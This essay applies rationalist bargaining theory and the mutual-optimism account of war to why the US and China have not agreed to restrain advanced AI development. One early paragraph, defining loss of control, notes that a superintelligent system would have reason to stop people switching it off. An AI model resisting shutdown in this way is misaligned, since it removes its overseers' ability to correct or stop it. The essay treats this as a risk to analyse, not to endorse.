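# Mutual optimism and private information as causes of failed restraint between AI rivals

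## Why rational rivals should prefer a deal to a costly contest

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Policymakers in both countries have spoken of its dangers, but the two countries have no agreement to slow its development. Political scientists who study war face a similar puzzle. Fighting harms both sides, so a settlement that avoids it should leave both better off, yet wars still happen. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Each then expects to do well, which later writers call mutual optimism. If the same thing happens in AI, restraint could fail because each side is confident that it will win, or that the AI it builds in a hurry will stay under human control.

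Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Xi wanted AI kept "always under human control", while Trump argued for unfettered development to preserve the American lead (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthrough. After another meeting in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits what either country may build. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson had seen little sign of an AI arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026), and the autumn meetings did not produce one.

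Much of the worry concerns systems more capable than today's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. Loss of control means that advanced AI acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. Such a system might harm people without being hostile, for instance by using up resources they need while pursuing some other goal. It would also have reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would defeat almost any goal.

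Negotiated restraint is an agreement between the rivals to slow, limit or pause the development of advanced AI, with some division of the benefits. Without such an agreement, the rivals are in a race, in which each side builds as fast as it can and accepts more risk.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard model of the puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they could split in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount a > 0 and B an amount b > 0.

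On average, then, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Suppose a settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers this to fighting whenever x is larger than p − a. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − b, or equivalently, whenever x is smaller than p + b. So both sides prefer any settlement in which A's share lies between p − a and p + b to fighting. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the amount that fighting would destroy.

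Suppose A is somewhat stronger, with a probability of winning of p = 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1 of a prize worth 1. A expects 0.5 from a fight and B expects 0.3, for a total of 0.8. A settlement saves the remaining 0.2, which the two can share. Both do better than they would by fighting if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7.

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that even a state that is certain to lose keeps some leverage. If A is sure to win but the war would cost it 0.1, A nets 0.9, so it has reason to leave B anything up to 0.1 to avoid fighting. He also argues that an unfair starting division does not lead to war by itself. Suppose A already holds 0.8 of the prize in the case above. B has only 0.2 and would get 0.3 by fighting, so its complaint is credible. But A expects only 0.5 from a war and would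 rather hand over some of what it holds, so the division changes without a war.

The result rests on three assumptions that Fearon lists. First, both sides know that there is some true probability p of A winning, and the simple calculation also assumes that they agree on its value. Second, leaders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning that they like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals, so there would be room for a deal even if war were costless. The result could fail if a leader were risk-seeking, but Fearon doubts that many have been, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the prize must be divisible, or the sides must be able to compensate each other in another way.

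The costs a and b measure what fighting costs each side relative to the value of the prize. Suppose a war would cost each side the equivalent of $10 billion. If the prize is worth $100 billion, each side's cost is 0.1 and the bargaining range is 0.2 wide. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the same war costs each side only 0.01 and the range shrinks to 0.02. For the same damage, a bigger prize means a narrower bargaining range, which matters a good deal for AI because some people expect it to determine who runs the world.

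### From war to AI

Fearon wrote about war, but the puzzle carries over to competition short of war. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that arming is puzzling for the same reason: it diverts resources to reach an outcome that the rivals could have negotiated. (Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to conflict between humans and AI systems, which is a different question from whether two states can agree to slow down.)

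For AI, the model describes both the development race and an attack on the rival's AI programme, by cyber means or by force. Discussions often conflate these two contests.

| | Development race | Attack on a rival's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | The economic and military benefits of leading in advanced AI | The same benefits, which the attacker wants to keep out of the rival's hands |
| Contest | Each side builds as fast as it can | Sabotage, cyberattack or a strike on data centres |
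| Meaning of p | A's chance of coming out ahead | A's chance of coming out ahead once the attack has run its course |
| Settlement | Negotiated restraint | The would-be attacker holds off in return for limits, access or assurances |
| Costs | Money, a greater danger of war, a greater danger of losing control | Physical damage, retaliation, escalation between nuclear powers |

The size of the prize is disputed. The largest would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state or coalition can constrain its holder. Fearon doubts that AGI would give a state this advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he notes that North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To gain such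 an advantage, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of an opponent's weapons at once, with no chance to rehearse, or build a near-perfect defence against every means of delivery, including smuggling. Fearon thinks neither is likely. If he is right, the military part of the prize is smaller than many people fear, and the costs of racing are larger relative to it. But another contributor to the volume, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI will shape their behaviour whether or not those beliefs are correct.

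Two states cannot each hold half of a decisive strategic advantage, but they could still divide the prize by trading computer chips, access to AI models, markets and security guarantees. A state that gives up ground on one can ask for more of another. Chips already serve as something like a bargaining chip between the United States and China. China objects to American export controls on them, and Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. A side that expects to lead the race could offer chips in exchange for restraint.

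The direct expense of competing is probably the smaller part of what rivals stand to lose. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that arms control agreements in general save some military investment, but their larger benefit is avoiding the crisis or war that might otherwise follow. With AI, rivals also risk losing control of the technology, and that risk grows if a race takes time and money away from safety research.

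### Racing and attacking

The two contests need separate treatment because a state's chances can differ widely between them. A country falling behind in development may still be capable of wrecking a data centre.

The option to attack can change which deals a rival will accept. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning the development race, and racing costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value. A then expects 0.7 from racing and B expects 0.1, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize. Now suppose B can also attack, which would make the contest even and cost each side 0.15. Each side would expect 0.35 from that contest, so without a deal B attacks. The bargaining range for A's share is now 0.35 to 0.65, and B would reject every deal in the earlier range.

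B's threat works only while B expects to gain from attacking. If escalation would do 0.5 of damage to each side, B expects no net gain from it, goes back to racing, and loses its leverage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They make an exception if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites a war game simulating a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The players did not face real retaliation, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to attack than of what governments would do.

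*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts earlier signalling games, by Fearon and by the political scientist Robert Powell, to a case in which State A is approaching a decisive strategic advantage. State B must choose whether to start a preventive conflict before A gets there, but only A knows whether it would go on to violate B's sovereignty. B's decision therefore depends on whether it expects A to show restraint as well as on who is ahead, since being second to a restrained winner might be tolerable.

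### Where the analogy strains

Unlike most wars, a race has no recognisable beginning, because nobody declares it and most of the activity looks like ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the early nuclear competition nor clear signs that China is trying to get there first, though they fear that American talk of a race could bring one about. So there may be no single moment at which both governments compare a deal with the alternative. If they bargain, they do so while the contest is under way and the odds are changing.

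The model also treats each state as one decision-maker. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear its burdens, though he thought such cases very important in practice. They are hard to set aside in AI, where Ferguson describes one race between superpowers and another among a handful of companies, because a company can profit from a race that leaves its country worse off.

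Another difference is that AI development produces things as well as destroying them, whereas war only destroys. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that continued scaling could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Delaying that progress is a sacrifice, but Fearon's model assumes that peace has no cost. Slantchev allows for a costly peace. If restraint costs each side k, the bargaining range runs from p − a + k to p + b − k. In the first example, with p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, a k of 0.04 narrows the range from 0.5–0.7 to 0.54–0.66. At k = 0.1 the range disappears, and even rational rivals with identical estimates will race. The case for a deal therefore requires that racing waste more than restraint does.

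The analogy is weakest when it comes to loss of control. In Fearon's model one side always wins, since p and 1 − p sum to one. In an AI race both sides may lose, because a system that escapes one country's control could harm the other just as badly. Counting this harm as a cost to each side increases a and b and so widens the bargaining range, provided that both sides believe the danger is real. But much of the harm would fall on countries outside the negotiations, and neither a nor b includes it. The two rivals could therefore agree to a deal that leaves everyone else with more risk than they would have accepted.

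### What can keep rivals from a deal

Because there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, some familiar explanations for fighting fail, at least in their usual form. A prize worth the risk is not enough to explain a fight, since in the first example both sides expect to gain from fighting, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, but would do better with a deal. The lack of a world government to restrain them does not by itself explain why they would reject terms that both prefer.

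Fearon finds two mechanisms that can explain why rational states fail to reach a deal and fight instead. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and may bluff or conceal them to get better terms. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer the deal but one of them would later gain by breaking it. An indivisible prize could also prevent a deal in principle, but Fearon finds this less convincing because states have often bought territory or linked one dispute to another. The calculations above gave both sides the same estimate of p, but real rivals may disagree about who would win, which makes mutual optimism possible.

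## How confidence in winning removes the room for a deal

Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973) covers about three centuries of conflict. Its central claim is that countries in a serious dispute bargain according to how strong they believe they are. If they agree on who is stronger, the weaker one can give way and avoid a war it would probably lose, but if they disagree, each thinks the other is asking for more than its strength justifies. Blainey therefore called war "a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). He concluded that a lopsided balance of power keeps the peace better than an even one.

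Blainey also thought that leaders tend to be too optimistic. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, quotes Blainey's view that most nations went to war with unjustified optimism, and that the leaders on each side expected to win. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, Blainey thought war highly likely when both sides expect an easy victory, and unlikely when they expect to win only after long fighting. So leaders can be too optimistic about how hard it will be to win as well as about their chances.

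The Hoover review lists seven factors behind these estimates, and Lehmann counts eight in the latest edition. They include how much force a country can deploy where the fighting would happen, how other countries will react, how united each side is at home, and whether its economy can sustain the war. Ideology, the temperament of leaders and memories of earlier wars also matter. Two governments can agree on the number of tanks and still disagree about most of these factors.

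### When no settlement is left

The bargaining model makes Blainey's claim precise. So far both sides have agreed on A's chance of winning. Now let p be A's estimate of its own chance, and let r be B's estimate of its own chance. Fighting still costs them a and b. A will accept no less than p − a of the prize, and B no less than r − b. The prize is worth 1, so no settlement can satisfy both when

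(p − a) + (r − b) > 1, which is the same as p + r − 1 > a + b.

The sum of the two estimates exceeds one by p + r − 1. If this excess is larger than the combined costs of fighting, a + b, there is no bargaining range. If it is smaller, a range remains, with a width of a + b − (p + r − 1).

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and each side's losses from fighting would be worth 0.1 of the prize. A demands at least 0.6 of the prize and B at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no deal is possible. If each side's losses would be 0.2 instead, A demands 0.5 and B demands 0.4, and both would accept any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6. Their optimism is the same in both cases. Mutual optimism always shrinks the bargaining range, but whether it removes the range depends on how large the losses from fighting would be.

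Fearon gives an extreme example in which two sides are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If both are certain they will win, each demands $80. War would have to cost each side more than $50 before they could agree on a split.

Leaders act on the costs they expect. If a war would cost each side 0.2 but both expect a short one that costs 0.1, they will find no deal, as in the first case. This is why Blainey's point about easy victories matters. A larger prize lowers a and b, because they measure costs relative to it. If racing to build advanced AI costs each side only 0.01 of what it hopes to win, estimated chances of winning that add up to 1.03 are enough to rule out a deal.

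Slantchev breaks the excess into two factors, how much the sides disagree about A's strength and how much that strength affects A's chance of winning. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning if it is strong and a 0.3 chance if it is weak, and neither side knows which it is. A is 90% sure that it is strong, while B thinks there is only a 20% chance of that. The disagreement is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the effect of strength is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Their product, an excess of 0.35, is more than the combined costs of 0.2, so there is no room for a deal. If A's chance were 0.6 when strong and 0.4 when weak, the same disagreement would give an excess of only 0.14, and a deal would still be possible.

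When an untested technology might prove decisive, the outcome of a contest depends heavily on whether it does, so even a modest disagreement about it can block a settlement. Advanced AI may be such a technology.

Blainey thought that fighting ends such disagreements because it is the most objective test of power. Slantchev explains that the stronger side tends to do better in battle and both sides see the results, so their estimates gradually converge, although luck can mislead them along the way. In the first case, A's estimate was 0.7, B's was 0.6, and each side's costs were 0.1. Suppose early defeats lower B's estimate to 0.45 while A's stays at 0.7. B now demands only 0.35, so a deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.65 becomes possible. But if victories raise A's estimate to 0.8, B's must fall below 0.4 before they can settle. Most wars end while both sides could still fight, which makes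 sense if they stop once their estimates are close enough.

### What the condition does not require

Two sides can be mutually optimistic even if one of them expects to lose. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.4, the estimates add up to 1.3, because A gives B only a 0.1 chance. In an AI race, a country that knows it is behind could still hold out for more than the leader will offer, because it thinks the gap is smaller than the leader does.

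Two sides can also be wrong about the odds and still have room for a deal. Suppose the true odds are even, but both sides believe that A has a 0.8 chance of winning. With costs of 0.1 each, they can agree on any division that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9. B loses a good deal of the prize because of the mistake, but the mistake does not cause a war. Blainey himself scorned "miscalculation" as an explanation. According to the Hoover Institution review, he thought it merely described the situation, because at least one side has misjudged its bargaining power on the eve of every war.

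| Case | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Cost to each | A's minimum | B's minimum | A's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think they are the favourite | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No deal |
| Same estimates, costlier fight | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| B expects to lose | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | No deal |
| Both make the same mistake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

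All of this assumes that the two sides can propose any division they like. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, study crises in which only one settlement is available and either side can reject it by fighting. They show that there is then some risk of war if even one side might be optimistic. Suppose the settlement is an even split, fighting costs each side 0.1, and both agree that A has a 0.7 chance of winning. A expects 0.6 from fighting, so it rejects the even split, even though both sides would have preferred a 0.7–0.3 split to war. For the same reason, the country that is ahead in AI might reject a proposal that both freeze development where it stands, but accept a freeze that came with some compensation.

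Fearon also shows, contrary to Blainey, that two sides can agree on each side's chance of winning and still fight, because one misjudges how much the other would suffer. If both give A a 0.6 chance of winning, B will concede a share of the stakes up to 0.6 plus its own losses from fighting. If A thinks those losses are 0.3 when they are really 0.1, A may demand 0.8, but B will concede no more than 0.7.

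### Where the estimates come from

The simplest reason for conflicting estimates is that rivals know different things. Fearon points out that governments guard their military secrets and often know better than anyone else what an ally will fight for. Under his strict definition of rationality, two people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so private information is the only fully rational source of disagreement.

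Real analysts fall short of this standard, because war is complicated and people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. One army may build its plans around attack while its rival prepares a defence it believes will stop any attack. Slantchev notes that each can then expect its own doctrine to work, and the more faith they have in those doctrines, the further apart their estimates will be.

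The two sides may also imagine different routes to victory. In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, the political scientist Debs (2024) asks how a country much weaker than its rival could see such a route. In his model, a strong country makes an offer to a weak one, and they fight if the weak one refuses. The fight may settle the dispute for good, or it may be indecisive, in which case they bargain a second time. Each is unsure of the other's military capabilities and of its resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses of war.

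Under some conditions, the strong country opens with a harsh offer because it hopes the weak country's forces will collapse, which would spare it from making concessions later. The weak country refuses because it hopes to survive the first round and get a better offer from an opponent that has tired of the war. For this to happen, the weak country's prospects must depend mainly on its capabilities, and the strong country's mainly on its resolve. Both sides can then see a way to win, even though they face the same imbalance of forces. Debs uses the model to explain the Pacific War of 1941–45, in which Japan was the weaker side.

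An AI race between unequal rivals could produce a similar pair of hopes. The leading country might expect to pull so far ahead that its rival no longer matters, while the rival might expect the leader to lose the political will to keep paying for the race.

Other sources of optimism have little to do with evidence. As Fearon notes, Blainey attributed much wartime optimism to moods that facts could not justify, including nationalist fervour. Slantchev gives the example of Melos, a small island that Athens ordered to surrender in 416 BC. The Melians admitted that they were outnumbered but trusted that the gods and the Spartans would help them. No help came, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

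Organisations can mislead their leaders too. Generals may hide bad news to avoid looking incompetent, or exaggerate their prospects because they want glory. Slantchev quotes H. H. Asquith, Britain's prime minister when the First World War broke out, who joked that the War Office had separate figures for deceiving the public, the Cabinet and itself.

### Leaders on the eve of war

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is Fearon's clearest historical example. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 0.95, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to 1.45. Their combined losses from war would then have had to equal at least 0.45 of the prize's value to leave any room for a deal. Japan had repeatedly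 offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, but Russia had made no real concessions in return.

Much of the disagreement came from what Japan knew. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and it understood how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Most European observers shared Russia's low opinion of Japan's chances. The main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew more about its forces. This suggests that the estimates differed because of unequal information as well as prejudice.

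But the case does not isolate the effect of disagreement about who would win. Russia also refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to attack, which is a judgement about Japan's willingness to fight. Japan's estimate depended on striking at once, so Japan had a reason not to prolong the bargaining.

The First World War is one of Blainey's favourite examples. The Hoover Institution review quotes his evidence from the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who said that many Germans had given in to the temptation to overestimate their country's strength. Leaders also underestimated the losses the war would bring. Lehmann notes that policymakers ignored the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch, who had predicted a long and murderous war fought from trenches in a study published in 1897–98. In the model, policymakers' estimates of a and b were too low, which would have narrowed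 the bargaining range even if they had agreed about who would win.

Historical cases like these can mislead because the losers' optimism is easy to see afterwards. Lehmann calls Vladimir Putin's expectations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine a classic example of unjustified optimism. But Debs points out that most Western analysts also predicted a quick Russian victory. By one widely used measure, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. Since people with no reason to flatter Putin made the same mistake, the failure of the attack on Kyiv does not by itself show that wishful thinking produced his estimate.

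*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) describes why it is hard to judge an estimate from a single outcome. If a general claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses, the estimate may have been bad, or the general may have been unlucky. Telling the difference would require collecting many such estimates and checking whether generals who claimed a 70% chance won about 70% of the time. Important battles are too rare for that, and leaders seldom put numbers on their expectations.

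A list of wars also leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Leaders in those crises may have been just as confident but still settled because they expected heavier losses from fighting. The cases can still show that particular leaders held conflicting estimates and refused terms because of them. The Japanese chief of staff's estimate is valuable evidence because he gave it before the war, when nobody knew the result.

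Statistical studies can cover more than hand-picked wars. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub examined secret alliances in a 2016 article on how conflicts begin. A country with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realises, so both may expect to do well. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent anticipates, and concluded that mutual optimism is a significant factor in conflict. This supports Blainey's argument only indirectly, because a secret alliance does not show what either government thought its chances were.

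### Overconfidence in surveys and experiments

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of hindsight by testing people's judgement directly. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements about world affairs and estimated the chance that each was true, producing about 63,000 estimates in total. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

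This kind of overconfidence is different from optimism, because people can also be too sure of losing. If both sides are too sure that the same side will win, they can still reach a deal. A second result from the same study is closer to Blainey's claim. Friedman asked half of a group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110%. This may be because people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

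Two rival governments are in a similar position if each estimates its chance of winning. If the same bias affected their estimates, the two would add up to 1.1 even if both governments had identical information. That would remove the bargaining range only if the combined costs of fighting were below 0.1, so a deal would still be possible in the example with costs of 0.1 each. The bias might therefore matter most where the prize is very large, or where it adds to an existing disagreement.

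The survey measured quick intuitions, but governments usually deliberate before they go to war. Friedman argues that first impressions still shape later judgements, and that leaders often decide without much systematic analysis, as the Bush administration did before invading Iraq. However, he also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the forecasts were underconfident overall. His own sample included no Chinese officials, so it cannot show whether they have the same bias as American officials.

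Overconfidence also seems to respond to correction. Some officials spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes before they took the survey. Their average error score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a real improvement for so little effort, but they would have done better still, scoring 0.25, by answering 50% to every question.

Johnson and colleagues (2012) tested whether confident people choose more aggressive policies by giving participants hypothetical crises involving a hostage-taking, a counter-insurgency campaign and a coup. Participants could choose responses ranging from concessions through negotiation to military attack. The more confident they were that their chosen policy would succeed, the more aggressive it tended to be. Political conservatism and support for using force against Iraq and Iran also predicted more aggressive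 choices.

The experiment supports part of Blainey's argument, but it cannot show that confidence causes aggression. Someone who already favours an attack may talk themselves into believing it will work. The experiment also measured confidence in a policy, and a person can be confident that a concession will succeed. In a closer test of mutual optimism, two opponents would estimate their chances of beating each other and then bargain, and researchers would check whether talks failed more often when the sum of their estimates was higher.

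*Fortune Favours the Bold* uses a computer simulation to argue that overconfidence can bring advantages in war. If so, competition between states would not necessarily eliminate this bias, despite the harm it does. The same work cites evidence that such biases often grow stronger in groups and organisations, though Friedman finds the evidence on groups mixed, with discussion sometimes correcting individual errors and sometimes making them worse.

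### Why disagreement needs a further cause

If rivals' estimates conflict because of private information, sharing that information seems an easy remedy. Fearon argues that rational leaders should distrust their own estimates, because they know the other side has information they lack. By pooling what they know, they could reach a common estimate, which would restore the bargaining range.

In the first example, A and B estimate their chances at 0.7 and 0.6 and find no deal. Suppose they share their information and agree that A's chance is 0.55. A would then accept anything above 0.45, and B would concede anything up to 0.65. A deal between those figures would leave both better off than fighting, so they have a reason to talk. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (2020) raises the related objection that, even without talks, an enemy's eagerness to fight should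 make a rational country less sure of winning.

Fearon argues that disagreement about strength does not fully explain war between rational states. Something must also stop them from sharing what they know or believing what they hear. Japan wanted a compromise in 1904 and might have got better terms if Russia had understood how strong the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not prove its strength by revealing its war plans without making them less likely to work.

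## How hidden information and bluffing keep estimates apart

Rivals who pooled what they know could often find a deal, but each also wants better terms for itself. Fearon argues that this gives both sides a reason to bluff and to doubt what they hear, which undermines the exchange of information. Even careful leaders who avoid wishful thinking can therefore hold estimates of their own chances of winning that add up to more than one, and have no easy way to reconcile them.

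### A gamble on the rival's weakness

Suppose B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A would win a fight with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. Given what A can see, B is weak with probability 0.6. The prize is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A demands a share of the prize, and B either accepts what is left or fights.

A weak B has a 0.2 chance of winning, so it expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a fight and will let A take up to 0.9. A strong B has a 0.6 chance, so it expects 0.5 and will let A take up to 0.5. A therefore has two sensible demands. If it asks for 0.5, either type of B accepts. If it asks for 0.9, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, and A ends up with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 on average. A demand in between would still lead a strong B to fight and would get less from a weak one.

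| | A's payoff if B is weak (probability 0.6) | A's payoff if B is strong (probability 0.4) | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A demands 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3, after a fight | 0.66 |
| A knows which B it faces | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The risky demand gives A 0.66 on average and the safe one only 0.5, so A chooses the risky one, and conflict follows 40% of the time. If A knew which type of B it faced, it could demand the most that B would concede and would average 0.74. The 0.08 gap between 0.74 and 0.66 is the 0.2 that a fight destroys multiplied by the 40% chance of a fight.

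Fearon finds the same trade-off in a more general model. A larger demand raises the risk of war but gets A more if B gives way. Unless A's own losses from fighting are large, its best demand carries some risk of war. A knowingly takes that risk because B will probably give way.

A is more careful when fighting does more damage. If fighting did 0.3 of damage to each side, a weak B would give up the whole prize to avoid it, and a strong B would concede 0.7. The safe demand would then give A 0.7, and the risky one 0.64 on average. With damage of only 0.1, A makes the risky demand if it thinks the chance that B is weak is above one in three. With damage of 0.01, a chance of one in twenty is enough. Since a larger prize makes the damage from fighting relatively smaller, a government that expects AI to decide who runs the world has reason to make the risky demand even when its rival is probably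 strong.

### Mutual optimism without bias

Before making its demand, A estimates its chance of winning at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. A strong B knows that its own chance is 0.6. These estimates add up to 1.24, which exceeds 1 by more than the combined costs of 0.2. After costs, A expects 0.54 from a fight and a strong B expects 0.5, so no division can satisfy both unless A learns more. This is mutual optimism, and it arises here without either side reasoning badly.

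A weak B puts its chance at 0.2, so the two estimates add up to only 0.84, and A is too pessimistic. If A fought every B it met, it would win 64% of the time, as it predicts. But it fights only the strong ones, and wins 40% of those fights. A historian who studied only the wars would find that A had overestimated its chances before every one of them. Some of the overconfidence that Blainey found may have arisen this way. The overconfidence in Friedman's survey of officials needs another explanation, because Friedman scored all their answers, not only those that led to trouble.

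Hidden information can also cause a fight when mutual optimism is too mild to rule out a deal. If the cost of fighting rises to 0.15 for each side, A expects 0.49 from a fight and a strong B expects 0.45, so both would accept any division that gives A between 0.49 and 0.55. But A gets more on average by demanding 0.95, the most that a weak B would concede. That demand gives A an average of 0.67, compared with 0.55 from the safe demand, which either type of B would accept. A strong B rejects the higher demand and fights, even though a deal was possible.

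Uncertainty causes this problem only because one side knows more than the other. If B also didn't know whether it was strong, both sides would give A a 0.64 chance of winning. If fighting cost each side 0.1, both would then prefer a deal over fighting as long as A got between 0.54 and 0.74.

Lawsuits pose a similar puzzle, since a trial is expensive and the parties could settle. Fearon notes that scholars first explained trials by the parties' conflicting expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to what each party privately knows about the strength of its own case. He likewise traces the mutual optimism in Blainey's account of war to private information.

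### Why A does not believe B

A wants to know the truth and a strong B has no reason to hide it, so why doesn't B just tell A? Fearon similarly asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't simply ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

Suppose B announces that it is strong, and A believes it and lowers its demand from 0.9 to 0.5. A weak B would also announce that it is strong, because it would then keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.1. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. It still puts the chance that B is weak at 0.6 and still demands 0.9, so the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. Fearon proves that announcements B can make without any loss to itself have no effect in this kind of bargaining, as long as A does not choose its demand at random.

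In July 1914, German leaders reasoned like A. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the German ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders had already dismissed such warnings as bluster. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, feared that Britain and France might make the same mistake, taking German talk of mobilisation for a bluff and answering it with a bluff of their own.

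Bethmann was also hiding his support for Austria's plan to crush Serbia. He did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, which would have cost him support from the Social Democrats at home and from the British public. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

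States also conceal their strength, as Japan did before its 1904 war with Russia. A historian quoted by Fearon thinks the Japanese army's policy of secrecy may have contributed to Russia's contempt for that army. If so, the secrecy that helped Japan win also made the war harder to avoid. Fearon is more cautious about this mechanism than about bluffing. He calls it plausible that concealment explains some disagreements about strength, but says nobody had yet worked out the theory.

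### What makes a signal believable

A claim is believable when a weak state would not want to make it. Fearon lists five ways states back up their words: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt their leaders at home if the commitments proved false.

To convince A that B is strong, a signal must be too expensive for a weak B to fake. Suppose that once A knows which B it faces, the two split equally what they save by not fighting. A strong B would then get 0.6 of the prize and a weak one 0.2. A strong B gains only 0.1 by convincing A, because it could get 0.5 by fighting, while a weak B gains 0.4 by passing for strong. So if a signal costs both the same, a weak B will pay for it whenever a strong B would. A signal that works has to cost a weak B more than 0.4 and a strong B less than 0.1. A difficult military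 exercise might work if a badly trained army could carry it out only at ruinous expense.

Running a risk of war can also create the difference, since a strong state has less to fear from fighting, but the risk may have to be very large. Suppose B can mobilise its army, which leads to war with probability h and otherwise convinces A that B is strong. A weak B would get 0.2 by being honest. If it mobilised, it would get 0.1 if war came and 0.6 if it did not, an average of 0.6 − 0.5h, so bluffing would be worse than honesty only if h were above 0.8. A strong B would still mobilise at that level of risk, because it would expect about 0.52, against 0.5 from a certain fight. Conflict would then follow in about 32% of disputes, compared with 40% without the signal. This invented example shows why Fearon doubts that costly signals remove the danger of war. He thinks they can even increase it, because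 states may have to risk a war to prove that they would fight one.

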